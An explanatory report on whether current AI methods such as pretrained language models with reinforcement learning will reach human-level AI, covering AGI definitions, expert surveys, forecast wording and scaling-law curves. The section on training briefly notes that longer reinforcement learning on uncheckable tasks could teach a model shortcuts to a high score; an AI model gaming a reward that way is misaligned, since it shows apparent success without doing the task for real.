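# Whether current AI methods lead to human-level AI: the disagreement among experts and the record of slowing progress

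## Human-level AI, current methods and progress curves

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people do. Many researchers and companies call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though they set different standards for it. It has been a goal of the field since the 1950s. The leading companies now pursue it mainly with large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further on problems whose answers a computer can check. These models have improved fast, but AI researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters disagree about whether the same approach will reach human level. Part of the doubt comes from history, since many earlier AI methods also improved quickly at first and then slowed.

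### Whether, when and how fast

People who argue about this often conflate three questions: whether current methods will reach human-level AI, when human-level AI will arrive by any method, and whether progress will slow. Answering one settles very little about the others.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he expected human-level AI in five to ten years, though not from models built exactly like today's. "Maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs," he said, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found the company AMI Labs, went further at the same meeting, arguing that language models will never reach human level because they lack a world model, an internal model that predicts the consequences of actions. But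 he expects systems that learn from video to supply one, which he calls "the next AI revolution", so he is not predicting that AI will stall. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave much shorter dates at Davos, predicting that AI would take over all the work of software developers within a year and produce research worthy of a Nobel Prize in several fields within two.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of those who answered a question about their own area, 60% said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time working in it. Yet the survey's combined forecast did not reach a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every job until 2116.

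Progress can also slow and still reach human-level AI early. On an imaginary scale, AI might stand at 80 and gain 8 points this year, 4 the next, and half as many each year after that. It would pass a human level of 90 in the second year but never reach one of 97, because its score would level off at 96. The slowdown is the same in both cases. Only the remaining distance to human level differs, and nobody has a real scale that shows that distance.

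### What counts as human level

Grace and colleagues gave their respondents two definitions. The first, "high-level machine intelligence", requires machines that can do any task without human help, at a lower cost than people and to a higher standard. The second, "full automation of labor", requires the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude work where being human is essential, such as jury service, and both concern feasibility rather than adoption.

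A forecast date for human-level AI means little without the definition of the milestone. Respondents gave even odds of reaching the milestone for tasks by 2047, almost seventy years before the date for all occupations. The two dates should be close, since occupations consist largely of tasks, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ. The framing of the questions may explain the gap. People asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

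Companies define the goal more loosely. OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is a much lower bar than "every", and the Charter sets no limit on cost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was vaguer in a 2023 post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, kept AGI as the company's mission but did not define it. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. With AGI described this loosely, it is hard to see what observation could refute the announcement. The term once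 had contractual force in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer did.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, defines AGI much more exactly, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert predicted 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with a measured record of accurate forecasts, predicted 2047.

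A system might do all office work better than nearly any professional, but cost twice as much and be unable to wire a house. The institute would count it as AGI. Either its cost or its inability to wire a house would disqualify it under the definition in the survey by Grace and colleagues. Under OpenAI's Charter, whether it counts depends on how much of the economy's valuable work is physical.

Hassabis's definition requires greater cognitive ability and sets no limit on cost. His AGI must show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. He has proposed testing whether an AI given only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 can derive what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Despite this strict definition, Hassabis had cut his forecast to two or three years by October 2026, according to 程 (2026)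 in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Differences in definition therefore explain only some of the disagreement over dates.

Some forecasters avoid the problem by choosing a narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project, for example, tracks the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such an AI could arrive well before human-level AI under any of the definitions above.

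### How the training works

A current model owes its performance to pretraining, to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and to the computation it spends while answering, known as inference compute. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described all of them for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also printed a problem that is useful for following the process. For a number a greater than 1, find the sum of the real solutions of

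√(a − √(a + x)) = x.

The obvious method is to square both sides, isolate the remaining root and square again, which gives x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. This equation has four real roots, which add up to 0 because there is no x³ term. That sum is a tempting answer, but it is wrong because squaring introduced false solutions, and only one of the four roots satisfies the original equation. The correct sum is therefore that root alone, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. When a = 3, this equals 1, which is correct because √(3 − √4) = 1.

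**Pretraining.** The developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. DeepSeek trained its base model, which has 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, including a good deal of mathematics and code. Worked solutions are common in such text, and a network that predicts them well can also produce them, even though nobody programs in a definition of an equation. Given the nested roots, it writes something that looks like a solution, but it may well stop at the fourth-degree equation and answer 0.

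**Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.** For each question the DeepSeek team had the model write 16 separate attempts, and a simple program compared each final answer with the known one. The program also gave credit for the required format, but none for the quality of the reasoning in between. Each attempt then received a score relative to its group:

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the attempt's reward, m the mean reward of the 16 attempts and s their standard deviation. Suppose that 4 attempts at the nested-root problem are right and earn 1, while 12 answer 0 and earn nothing. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training program then makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less so, within limits on how far one update may move the model. If all 16 attempts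 fail, nothing separates them and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs pretraining to supply at least an occasional success.

DeepSeek applied this procedure to a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with no human-written solutions to imitate. During training, its average score on the 2024 AIME, a US competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and the word "wait" suddenly became common in them. In one attempt at the nested-root problem, an intermediate version reached the fourth-degree equation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. Nobody had directly trained the model to recheck its work this way, but the habit may have had precedents in the pretraining text, which Guo and colleagues note included many answers written by OpenAI's models.

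**Inference compute.** A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but the compute used per question can vary. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, which gives it room to check its work, for example by substituting each candidate root into the original equation. A user can also run the model many times and take the most frequent answer, which raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. Voting fails when the most frequent answer is wrong. If 12 of 16 attempts incorrectly answer 0, the vote returns 0.

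A reasoning model is a language model trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI announced the first, o1, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, along with its training method, in January 2025. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems in one attempt each, compared with 12% for its earlier GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The score rose smoothly with the compute used in both training and answering. But OpenAI plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps represent equal multiples, so steady gains required ever larger amounts of compute.

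All this depends on a check that is hard to game. For tasks such as writing, which have no such check, Guo and colleagues used human-made examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, because longer training could teach the model shortcuts to a high score. Following this reasoning, the research group Epoch AI gave a roughly three-in-five chance in a 2025 essay that an AI would prove theorems better than top human mathematicians by the end of 2027, and expected the automation of most other work to lag well behind.

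AI has recently made rapid progress in mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within the same ten days, AI systems helped to separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty and to settle a series of combinatorial conjectures, some of them for a 16-year-old running her own AI pipeline on a laptop. In software, the evaluation group METR had found by May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The Forecasting Research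 Institute compared this result with its own panel's forecasts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other new models have come out since. As of late November, people still set the research agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results.

### What "current methods" covers

In a 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found that 76% of the researchers it surveyed thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, while TechSpot reported it as doubt about adding computing power and data to current models. These claims differ, because a researcher who expects a language model with a new kind of memory to reach human level would agree that more compute and data are not enough but would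 not be skeptical about language models.

Each part that developers add to a model makes it harder to say whether the system still uses current methods. Tools are the easy case, because few people would call adding them a new method. DeepSeek-R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and Guo and colleagues thought it would not be hard to set up reinforcement learning for tool use.

Teams of agents, in which many copies of a model divide up a job, are harder to classify. Epoch AI's 2025 essay predicted that developers would train models for such teamwork, and treated it as one more way to use inference compute. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay on the route from human-level to superhuman AI, instead lists coordination between agents as a separate pathway, alongside scaling, paradigm shifts and AI that improves itself.

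Whether current methods can lead to human-level AI depends partly on what kind of memory the definition requires. A model can save notes to a file and reread them later without changing its parameters. Continual learning, a lasting improvement from experience after deployment, is a bigger change. In an interview with Big Technology, Hassabis named continual learning and better memory among the one or two big breakthroughs that AGI may need. He said scaling existing ideas might be enough, but he leaned towards thinking it would not be.

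Suppose that in a few years a large language model, trained by reinforcement learning and equipped with tools, meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, and that its developers update its parameters every night from the day's work. An optimist would say that current methods were enough, while Hassabis could say that continual learning was one of the missing breakthroughs, and both would have a case. LeCun's claim that language models will never reach human-level AI would be hard to defend, though he could still object if the system had learned from a great deal of video.

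A workable definition of "current methods" is based on how systems are trained. It covers large neural networks pretrained on human data, trained further by reinforcement learning, and run with long reasoning and tools. It includes systems that keep written notes or work as teams of copies, since these require no new kind of training, but excludes continual learning. This definition is a convention, and a forecaster who changes it can go from answering no to answering yes on whether current methods lead to human-level AI, without changing what they expect developers to build.

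## What surveys of experts show

The best-known survey evidence about current methods comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which found that 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up those methods would yield AGI. In most other surveys, pollsters ask when human-level AI will arrive by any method, and the answers range from a few years away to the next century. Much of that range comes from how pollsters word the question and whom they ask, but researchers also disagree widely when they answer identical questions.

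### Doubts about scaling

For its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) convened 24 experienced researchers to write about 17 topics and invited the rest of its community to answer questions on them. It received 475 responses. Academics made up 67% of respondents and corporate researchers 19%, while about 20% were students. Just over half came from North America. The 76% figure combines "unlikely" and "very unlikely" answers, so it doesn't distinguish people who gave scaling a modest chance from those who thought it hopeless.

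The 76% figure may also describe far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 31% those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body), and 36% those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the share for the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% comes from roughly 150 to 260 people who chose that topic. AAAI warned readers about this kind of self-selection in its results on embodied AI, but Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* gave the figure as a share of all 475.

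AAAI's panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and published its report in March 2025, so respondents to its survey had known reasoning models for six months at most, and some may have answered before there were any. Many of them may have taken "current AI approaches" to mean pretraining on ever more text. Their doubts are weak evidence about reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which was only starting to show results.

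Their answers about reasoning support the same conclusion. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of a system would need to be symbolic AI, meaning programs that work with explicit rules and logic, for it to reason at a human level. Of those who took the reasoning questions, 61.8% said at least half. Language models have since become much better at mathematics than that answer would suggest. Someone could defend the answer by pointing out that a proof checker is a symbolic program, but nobody has a rule for calculating what percentage of a system is symbolic.

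The question about scaling also did not cover whether AGI would arrive by other means. Fortune (2025) set the result beside LeCun's view that making large language models bigger will not be enough to reach human level, which is a fair comparison because both concern scaling alone. Neither supports the phrase "dead end" in the Live Science headline, because a method can be insufficient by itself and still supply most of what is needed. The chapter on embodied AI, in the same report as the 76% figure, found "no intrinsic obstacles" to building agents with human-level performance and suggested that researchers might already have some or even most of the building blocks.

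### Forecast dates

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys on when human-level AI will arrive. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, so self-selection is probably a smaller problem than in the AAAI survey. The forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 is based on 1,714 answers, and the forecast of a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116 is based on 774.

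Those answers are now three years old, and earlier rounds show how quickly such answers can change. In 2016 researchers gave machines even odds of outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the summer of 2022 and 2047 in October 2023, after ChatGPT had come out. The date for all occupations moved from 2136 to 2164, and then to 2116. Researchers seem to have been reacting to what they had just seen, which is a reason to discount the AAAI result as well, since AAAI polled its community just as reasoning models were appearing.

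AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers for its 2024 round and titled the results *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

Individual researchers also disagree more than a single date can show. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 answers and combined the questions about tasks and occupations. The median expert then gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. But a quarter of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Estimates of the chance of automating every occupation by 2100 clustered near zero and near certainty. Averaging the answers makes no sense because some were so extreme that the mean wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years.

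The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely AGI was before 2100, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked when AGI would arrive, assuming it does so before 2100, and the median answer was 2050. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance implied by that median date gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other, but the panel was still less confident than "experts expect AGI in 2050" suggests.

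The median expert on the panel also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it comes this century. Those dates describe a typical expert's uncertainty and would be the same even if all the members agreed. Disagreement between members is clearer in the panel's 2025 forecasts. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. The same two groups expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% and 10% of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040.

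Further AI progress did not bring the panelists' views together. The institute asked them in the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity scores 8 and the rise of humans scores 10. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their rating by more than a point, 11% lowered it by more than a point, and 74% stayed within a point of their first rating.

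### What the wording changes

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to different versions of their questions, which makes it possible to measure how the wording affects the answers. Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until a milestone reached a given probability. The other half estimated the probability that it would arrive within a given number of years. Adamczewski published the unprocessed answers, some of which appear below. 15% of respondents gave an answer below the 15th percentile, and 15% gave one above the 85th.

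| Question, 2023 survey | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance, every task | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Chance within 20 years, every task | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years, every task | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Years until a 50% chance, every occupation | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance within 20 years, every occupation | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| Chance within 50 years, every occupation | 0% | 10% | 60% |

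For tasks, respondents asked for a date gave a median of 20 years until the chance reached 50%. Those asked for probabilities gave a median of only 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years, which doubles the wait for the same event. Replacing "task" with "occupation" made an even larger difference, cutting the median chance within 20 years from 30% to 2%. Adamczewski also found that others had reported the result for tasks far more widely than the one for occupations, so the public mostly heard the earlier date.

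A little evidence favors the forecast for tasks. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their area had covered since they began working in it, and extended that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years implied by the forecast for tasks and far from the 93 years implied by the one for occupations. But the projection assumes a constant rate of progress, and human-level performance in every separate area might not produce a machine that can do a whole job.

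Differences in definition probably affected the forecasts less than who answered and how each group combined the answers. The institute's AGI is a much lower bar than AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence, so it should arrive well before it. Yet the institute's median expert put AGI at 2050, three years later than AI Impacts' 2047, in a survey taken more than two years after AI Impacts' own.

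None of this explains the spread within a single row of the table. Even after excluding the most extreme 15% of answers at each end, people who read the same description of the tasks expected the chance to reach 50% anywhere from 7 to 50 years away. Most of that spread is probably real disagreement, though some may come from people picturing different things.

A dispute over another of the institute's questions shows how this can happen. In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, the institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the "slow" one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, AI can make a short song as good as one from a major record label,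 and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

One critic objected that the slow scenario was already close to AGI and that the institute had offered no slower option, so someone who expected AI to stall in 2026 had to give the same answer as someone who expected robots that load dishwashers. One of the researchers behind the survey replied that panelists only had to pick the scenario that best matched their expectations, so the slow one also covered anything slower. The researcher added that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Two people who expect much the same future can give very different forecasts if one thinks a scenario describes near-AGI and the other thinks it describes the present.

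Another objection, which was harder to answer, was that the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario when the time came, not how probable each scenario was. A panelist who was certain that 30% would choose the slow scenario would answer 30, and so would one who thought that share only slightly more likely than any other. An expected vote share is also a poor guide to the chance of winning. A pollster can expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The researcher who had answered the first objection, writing in a personal capacity, defended the method because it allowed panelists to be rewarded for accurate answers. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to state that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger, writing that month, still described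 the 23% as a probability.

The correction does not undermine the panel's 2026 forecast of AGI, because this time the institute asked directly for a probability and a date. That question also depends on the panel's opinion, since AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panelists agree that it has. Any vagueness in how they judge this would make the forecast less precise, and if they are slow to agree, the recorded date of AGI's arrival will be later than the actual one.

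Critics have also attacked the wording of the AI Impacts surveys, mostly over human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the framing of the extinction question pushed respondents toward alarming answers. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that it had asked about such outcomes in four ways, and that the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. That is a reasonable defense of the extinction figure, but it does not apply to the surveys' forecast dates, which moved by decades when the wording changed. Even the extinction answers may depend on the format. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events.

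### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

The widest gap between two groups asked the same question comes from an Anthropic survey, *The AI expectations gap*. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) polled the company's staff and a sample of US adults in August 2026. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve. But a Nobel-level discovery is a much narrower milestone than human-level AI, and a person could expect the first by 2030 and the second decades later.

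Their answers about work are harder to compare. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers. Much of the work at Anthropic is programming and research, while the US workforce includes roofers and nurses, so both groups could be right. Staff also report saving more time with AI. On tasks that suit it, 59% of them said it cut the time to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. That experience gives staff a reason to expect more from AI, although a programmer's experience may be a poor guide to other jobs.

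Anthropic's employees also have an interest in their company's success, as do those of its competitors. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the competitors' leaders were predicting in 2025 that human-level AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029. Fortune noted that such predictions help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy.

Self-interest is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some employees have asked for ways to slow their own companies down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Two months later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill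 everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press, as Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported.

Some critics suspect that such warnings are themselves advertising, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety mentions this suspicion but calls it doubtful that companies gain from saying their technology will end humanity. Coxon's account is also hard to reconcile with this suspicion, because a former employee has less reason to promote the company. The account is some evidence that insiders believe what they say, but sincere people can be wrong, and a company that expects to build AGI soon tends to attract people who already expect the same.

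Academics have their own reasons to doubt that scaling is enough. According to the chapter, AI went through several "winters" after researchers promised too much, and the field learned to avoid speculating about the future. Universities also do not build the leading models, so an academic who concludes that scaling is enough concedes that the decisive work is happening elsewhere. And as van der Weij pointed out on the forum LessWrong, only 23% of AAAI's respondents gave priority to pursuing AGI directly, while 77% gave priority to designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. Such incentives might explain some of the doubt about scaling, though no survey has measured their effect.

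Superforecasters are the group with the least at stake. Their median date for AGI is 2047, close to the experts' 2050 and about two decades later than the dates company leaders were giving. That makes it harder to dismiss the experts' later dates as professional caution. But forecasters with little at stake can still be wrong, and by May 2026 a model had nearly matched the task length that the median superforecaster expected for the end of that year.

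Some people outside the AI companies also predict early dates. For *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Security and Technology polled people who mostly work on security policy. Most of them expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and few would profit directly if they were right. But "AGI-like" is a loose standard, and policymakers may take their view of AI partly from the companies.

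Other researchers have tried to find out whether the most prominent voices represent the field. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers because they thought "a few powerful voices" dominated the public debate. They believe their survey is the largest of its kind. Tech Brew (2025) covered an earlier survey by researchers who had made the same complaint. That survey found that people who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to favor fast development and to see more benefits than risks.

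By 2026 that link between expecting AGI and wanting speed looked weaker, at least inside the companies, where many of the people who expected the fastest progress were asking for it to be slowed. Researchers more widely may also want a slowdown. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is only indirect evidence of what researchers expect from current methods. A researcher who thought those methods were about to stall would have less reason to want a halt, but might still want one because of the harm that existing models can do.

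## What it means for a progress curve to flatten

People who expect AI to stall and people who expect it to keep improving often point to the same charts. A curve flattens when each additional unit of time, compute or money brings a smaller gain. Progress per year can hold steady while progress per dollar falls, and test scores can level off while AI keeps improving.

### Four shapes of growth

Most curves that people fit to AI results use one of four formulas. In the table, x is an input such as training compute, and y is the result.

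| Shape | Formula | Effect of ten times the input |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | y = a · 2^(x/d) | Depends on the starting point. If y doubles with every unit, going from 1 unit to 10 multiplies it by 512 |
| Power law | y = a · x^k | Always multiplies y by 10^k |
| Log-linear | y = a + b · log₁₀ x | Always adds b |
| Logistic (S-shaped) | y = A / (1 + (M/x)^B) | Adds little at first, most around the midpoint M, and almost nothing near the ceiling A |

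In AI, exponential growth usually describes change over time, such as the rise in yearly spending on compute. The other curve shapes more often describe how performance changes as compute increases.

A log-linear curve flattens per unit of compute from the start, as does a power law with an exponent between 0 and 1. Neither has a ceiling, so a developer who could keep multiplying compute would eventually reach any level. Only the logistic curve levels off. If its ceiling is 100%, its midpoint is 10 units of compute and B is 1, successive tenfold increases from 0.1 units raise the score from 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and then 99%.

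On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, the middle of an S-curve is hard to tell from a straight line. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) gives an example in which researchers ran a model up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution. Scores rose in an almost straight line from about 20% to 80%, and the S-shape appeared only when the chart covered a wider range of compute.

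### What a lower loss costs

The best-known power law in AI comes from pretraining. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss of language models, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the best use of a compute budget C, they found

L = (C₀/C)^0.05,

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

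Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) calls these returns extremely poor, which is true per unit of compute. But the loss is a logarithm, so a fall from 6 to 3 raises the typical probability of the right token from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. The essay also grants that GPT-3 was a very perceptible leap over GPT-2, and GPT-4 over GPT-3, each with about 70 times the compute of the model before. By the formula, that increase cuts the loss by only 19%. A small drop in loss can evidently come with a large gain in what a model can do, and the formula does not give the size of that gain.

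Nor can the loss keep falling forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues expected their curve to flatten before it reached zero, though they saw no sign of this in their data. Later researchers added a floor to the formula:

L = L∞ + A · C^(−α).

Only the part above L∞ now shrinks as a power law. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published results and shows that the exponent depends heavily on whether a floor is assumed. Nearly every study that assumed no floor found an exponent of about 0.05. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study estimated a floor of 1.69 and an exponent of 0.154 for the loss above it, though its data also give about 0.05 without a floor. With Chinchilla's estimates, halving the loss above the floor takes only about 90 times the compute, but no amount of compute could halve a total loss of 3, because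 1.5 is below the floor.

The survey also fits curves to data points read off OpenAI's published chart for GPT-4. A curve with a floor fits them almost perfectly, and clearly better than one without. The floor is an extra adjustable number, which always helps a fit, so this is only moderate evidence for that particular floor. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends reading such laws as descriptions of only the measured range.

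### Steady progress on growing budgets

A score that rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute already has diminishing returns per dollar. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the score, and the price of compute stays the same. Raising spending from $1 million to $10 million adds 10 points for an extra $9 million. The next 10 points cost another $90 million, and the 10 after that cost another $900 million.

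The same line shows steady progress over time only while spending grows exponentially. Forethought cites an estimate by Epoch AI that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, 10 points per tenfold increase becomes 6 points every year. Suppose the developer raises its spending from $250 million to $1 billion in one year, but can add only another $750 million each year after that. The yearly gains drop to 2.4 points, then 1.5, then 1.1, even though a tenfold increase in compute still adds 10 points. Someone who saw only the dates and scores would see the curve flatten and might conclude that the method had reached its limit.

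Developers also learn to get more from each unit of compute. Forethought used an estimate that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Combined with fourfold growth in compute, this makes "effective compute" grow twelvefold a year. In the example, that would bring 10.8 points a year, of which 4.8 would continue even if spending froze. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) argues that diminishing returns mean a growing burden as well as a flatter curve, because hardware, algorithms and systems all have to keep improving to make the next step affordable.

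Researchers have only a rough idea of how much progress would continue if spending were frozen. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year. But their estimates ranged from no reduction to fiftyfold, depending on which family of models they used to measure how much capability improves with more compute.

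### Scores near 0% and 100%

Percentage scores understate progress near the bottom and top of a test's scale. For many purposes, a fairer measure is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of questions a model gets right. Going from 2% to 4% raises the log-odds by 0.71, similar to the 0.81 gained by going from 10% to 20%. Going from 10% to 12% also adds two percentage points but raises the log-odds by only 0.20. At the top of the scale, going from 96% to 98% raises the log-odds by 0.71 again.

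If a score follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to its log-odds. The percentage seems to stagnate, then shoot up, then stagnate again, even though compute grows at a constant rate.

Forecasters have made this mistake. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) attributes part of the error in such forecasts to not seeing that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, and another part to doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would last.

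Log-odds also have problems. They are infinite at 0% and 100%, so analysts first trim extreme scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) trims them at 0.5% and 99.5%. On a test with 100 questions, a rise from 2% to 4% means two more right answers, which may be luck. A model that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice test will score about 25%. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes will stay at 95% because of the errors in the answer key.

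Equal steps in log-odds may also differ in value. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares an autopilot with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs. The autopilot is useless until it almost never fails, so nearly all its value comes from the last fraction of a percent of reliability. The other system would be transformative even if it rarely succeeded, so most of its value comes from raising its success rate above zero.

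### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins tests together

Since a single test distinguishes models only over part of the range, researchers have tried to connect easy tests with hard ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a logistic curve for each test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply the test separates models. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together using only the scores, not release dates or compute. The index combines 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

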